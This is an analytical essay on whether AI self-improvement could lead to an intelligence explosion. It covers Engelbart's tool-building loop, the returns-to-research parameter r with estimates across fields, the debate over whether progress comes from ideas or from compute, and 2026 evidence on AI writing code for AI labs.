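Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips, and programmers write new compilers using existing ones. Computing has improved in this way for about seventy years without stopping. This is a more specific counterexample to general exhaustion than Hall's example, the scientific community, because the tools are themselves programs and machines. But as in the rest of science, the number of people doing the work also grew.

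### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted to speed up this loop deliberately. In the early 1960s he imagined computers that would help trained users with every step of their thinking, including how to build better computers. In 2008 Robin Hanson asked why Engelbart hadn't taken over the world. If improvements in tools for making tools compound, a small group that kept its tools to itself might outgrow everyone else. The question became part of a long debate that year between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues.

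Yudkowsky replied that a gain compounds only if it goes back into making better tools. Suppose Engelbart expected cutting and pasting on a screen to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold the share of their effort spent struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the computer doesn't help them think of good arguments. Inventing better computers also depends mostly on thinking. A group's gains are smaller still if most of its technology comes from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own people 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

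Hanson doubted that modern tools had made office workers only 10% more productive than in the 1950s, especially at creating better tools. Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong test, and that without the mouse, computer science might not be far behind where it is now. Chip design is a better example for Hanson's side because, as one reader pointed out, nobody could place the two billion transistors of a new processor without current processors. The share of a productivity gain that people can put into making better tools therefore varies a lot between tools, and nobody in the exchange measured it.

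Yudkowsky's point about outside technology also applies to one group, not to computing as a whole. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this difference for AI laboratories, using a reproduction number much like the multiplier k. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.6 units of further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. Improvement would die out at either lab alone, but together the labs have a multiplier of 1.1. Engelbart's group could likewise have had a multiplier far below 1 while the computer industry's was above 1.

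### How fast research gets harder

Improvement can continue even as it gets harder, provided that the supply of research effort grows too. The returns parameter, r, measures this balance. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If A is the level of software and R is all the effort so far, then with suitable units:

A = Rʳ

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many of them run, so they supply effort in proportion to A:

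rate of change of R = c × A

Doubling A requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, work through examples in which the first doubling takes a month:

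| r | Work, compared with the previous doubling | Time, compared with the previous doubling | Next four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises over time. At r = 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months, though physical limits would lower r before then. When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls. The two equations combine into the power law from the discussion of flatline and runaway, with exponent p = 2 − 1/r. At r = 0.5, for example, p is 0 and software improves by the same amount in every period.

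But growth with r below 1 never stops. At r = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in the first ten months, a thousand times as good after about four and a half years, and a million times as good after about 91 years. The compiler that runs out of time never gets past 1.25 times its original speed.

People say that self-improvement "exhausts itself" both when it slows down and when it stops, although the two lead to very different futures. A process with r at 0.7 could go far beyond human ability, but more and more slowly. It would reach a ceiling only if r fell toward 0, as it does for an ordinary compiler that has already compiled itself. An r below 1 is therefore a reason to doubt an explosion, but not a reason to expect a plateau.

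### Estimates of r

Human research provides a way to estimate r before AI systems do all the work. Researchers count how often efficiency doubled over some period and divide by how often cumulative effort doubled. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
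| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for true-or-false puzzles such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to current AI. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. If AI did the research, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last at 0.8 and a third less time at 2.4, so the estimate is compatible with both a fizzle and an explosion. It also measures effort by counting paper authors, which misses any change in the average researcher's ability.

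The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, although most programmers don't invent algorithms. The same data suggest that some algorithms reach ceilings, since close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved over several decades even though computer science kept growing.

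The estimate for chips is consistent with studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors, which find that steady progress takes ever more researchers. At r = 5, each doubling of the technology takes 15% more work than the last, so a research staff of constant size would slow down. A staff that doubled along with the technology would finish each doubling in 43% less time than the one before. The studies show that ideas get harder to find, which is true at any positive r, including values well above 1.

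For today's AI software, Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4. They start from the measured efficiency gains, then raise the estimate for two things the measurements miss: improvements after training, such as better scaffolds, and new abilities. Each might double r. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the researchers in their scenario get no new computers. These adjustments are judgments, and the final range depends on them as much as on the data. Eth and Davidson give a 30% to 60% chance of a software-driven explosion if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

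They agree that r must eventually fall to 0, since a fixed computer can run only finitely many programs, but they see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. In early 2025, companies were using close to 10²⁶ to train their largest models. If the estimate for the brain is about right, training could become at least a hundred times as efficient before it matched human learning.

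### Ideas or computing power

Researchers made all these gains while their computers were rapidly improving, which let them run more experiments and test algorithms on larger models. Perhaps most of the new ideas depended on the extra computing power. If so, a million automated researchers with no new chips would soon run out of useful things to do. According to one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that never went directly into a released model.

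Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If training a model takes a tenth of the computing it used to, the same machines can run ten times as many experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running an experiment, and concentrate on scaffolds and prompts, which take little computing to test.

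The reply is weaker if small experiments become less informative as models grow. A method may work only at a large scale, and earlier researchers may have made quick progress because each new generation of chips let them work at a scale nobody had explored. In support of this, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

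They illustrate the danger with an extreme model. If T is computing power for training and A is the quality of the algorithms, then:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until someone buys more computers. However, Cunningham and colleagues give another possible reason why progress favored large models. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that would use more computing power because they expected to have more every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for and found different algorithms.

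The time needed to train each new model is a separate obstacle. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But the part used to shorten training can't also make the model more capable, so progress would accelerate less.

### AI in AI research in 2026

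By 2026 AI was doing a visible part of the work. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025.

Neither figure means that research is going eight times as fast. If a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, the researcher works only 1.4 times as fast overall. Engineers may also use AI to write code that wasn't worth writing before. Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions are more direct evidence about research, though they also come from the company. In these comparisons, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos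 Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether such help is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- The return to research, which is the same as r. Algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so they take it to be 1.
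- The effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms three times as efficient adds about 7 points.
- The effect of capability on research. This is the number they know least about.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% per point with continuous compounding. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point added about 9% to productivity.

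Dividing 9% by 15% gives a multiplier k of a little under 0.6. If k stayed at that level, feedback would eventually make growth somewhat more than twice as fast, but growth would still depend on new chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

That conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity. They list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold changes with each, if research effort still triples every year:

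| Improvement in algorithms per year | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% gain would be enough. But the fourfold productivity figure is the engineers' own impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which is not enough for any row of the table. Self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, so a controlled study is better evidence. An influential controlled study from 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower, though they were using much weaker models.

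An average over 16 points also hides variation. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and progress isn't, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

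Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model what might happen once AI does all the software research, and add a second loop in which a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. That result assumes that AI can replace people in every part of the research, which Anthropic's figures can't yet establish.

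### Causes that grew together

In the mid-2020s, staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, and algorithms improved about threefold. Researchers' ideas could have produced all the progress, or extra experiments could have, or any mixture of the two. We could tell these explanations apart only if one input grew without the other. If companies added a million automated researchers with no more chips, progress would speed up greatly if it came from ideas, but barely change if it came from experiments.

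Fast progress isn't a reliable sign of runaway feedback, because in Burtsev's model more money or researchers can speed it up without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.5 and a huge budget could improve faster than one with 1.1 and a small budget. When the number first rises above 1, the extra growth is too small to notice, especially if each new model takes months to build.

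Even real acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI keeps making one cheaper but can't improve the other. Total efficiency rises quickly at first but can never more than double. To distinguish this from the start of runaway self-improvement, researchers would need to know which parts of the work AI was improving and how much more each part could improve.

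Most of the necessary data exists only inside the companies, and none of them has published how much it spends on running AI for its own research. An experiment would be better than more records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, then comparing their progress. Because human researchers are expensive, a company could vary the amount of AI labor instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, but their answers would again be guesses.
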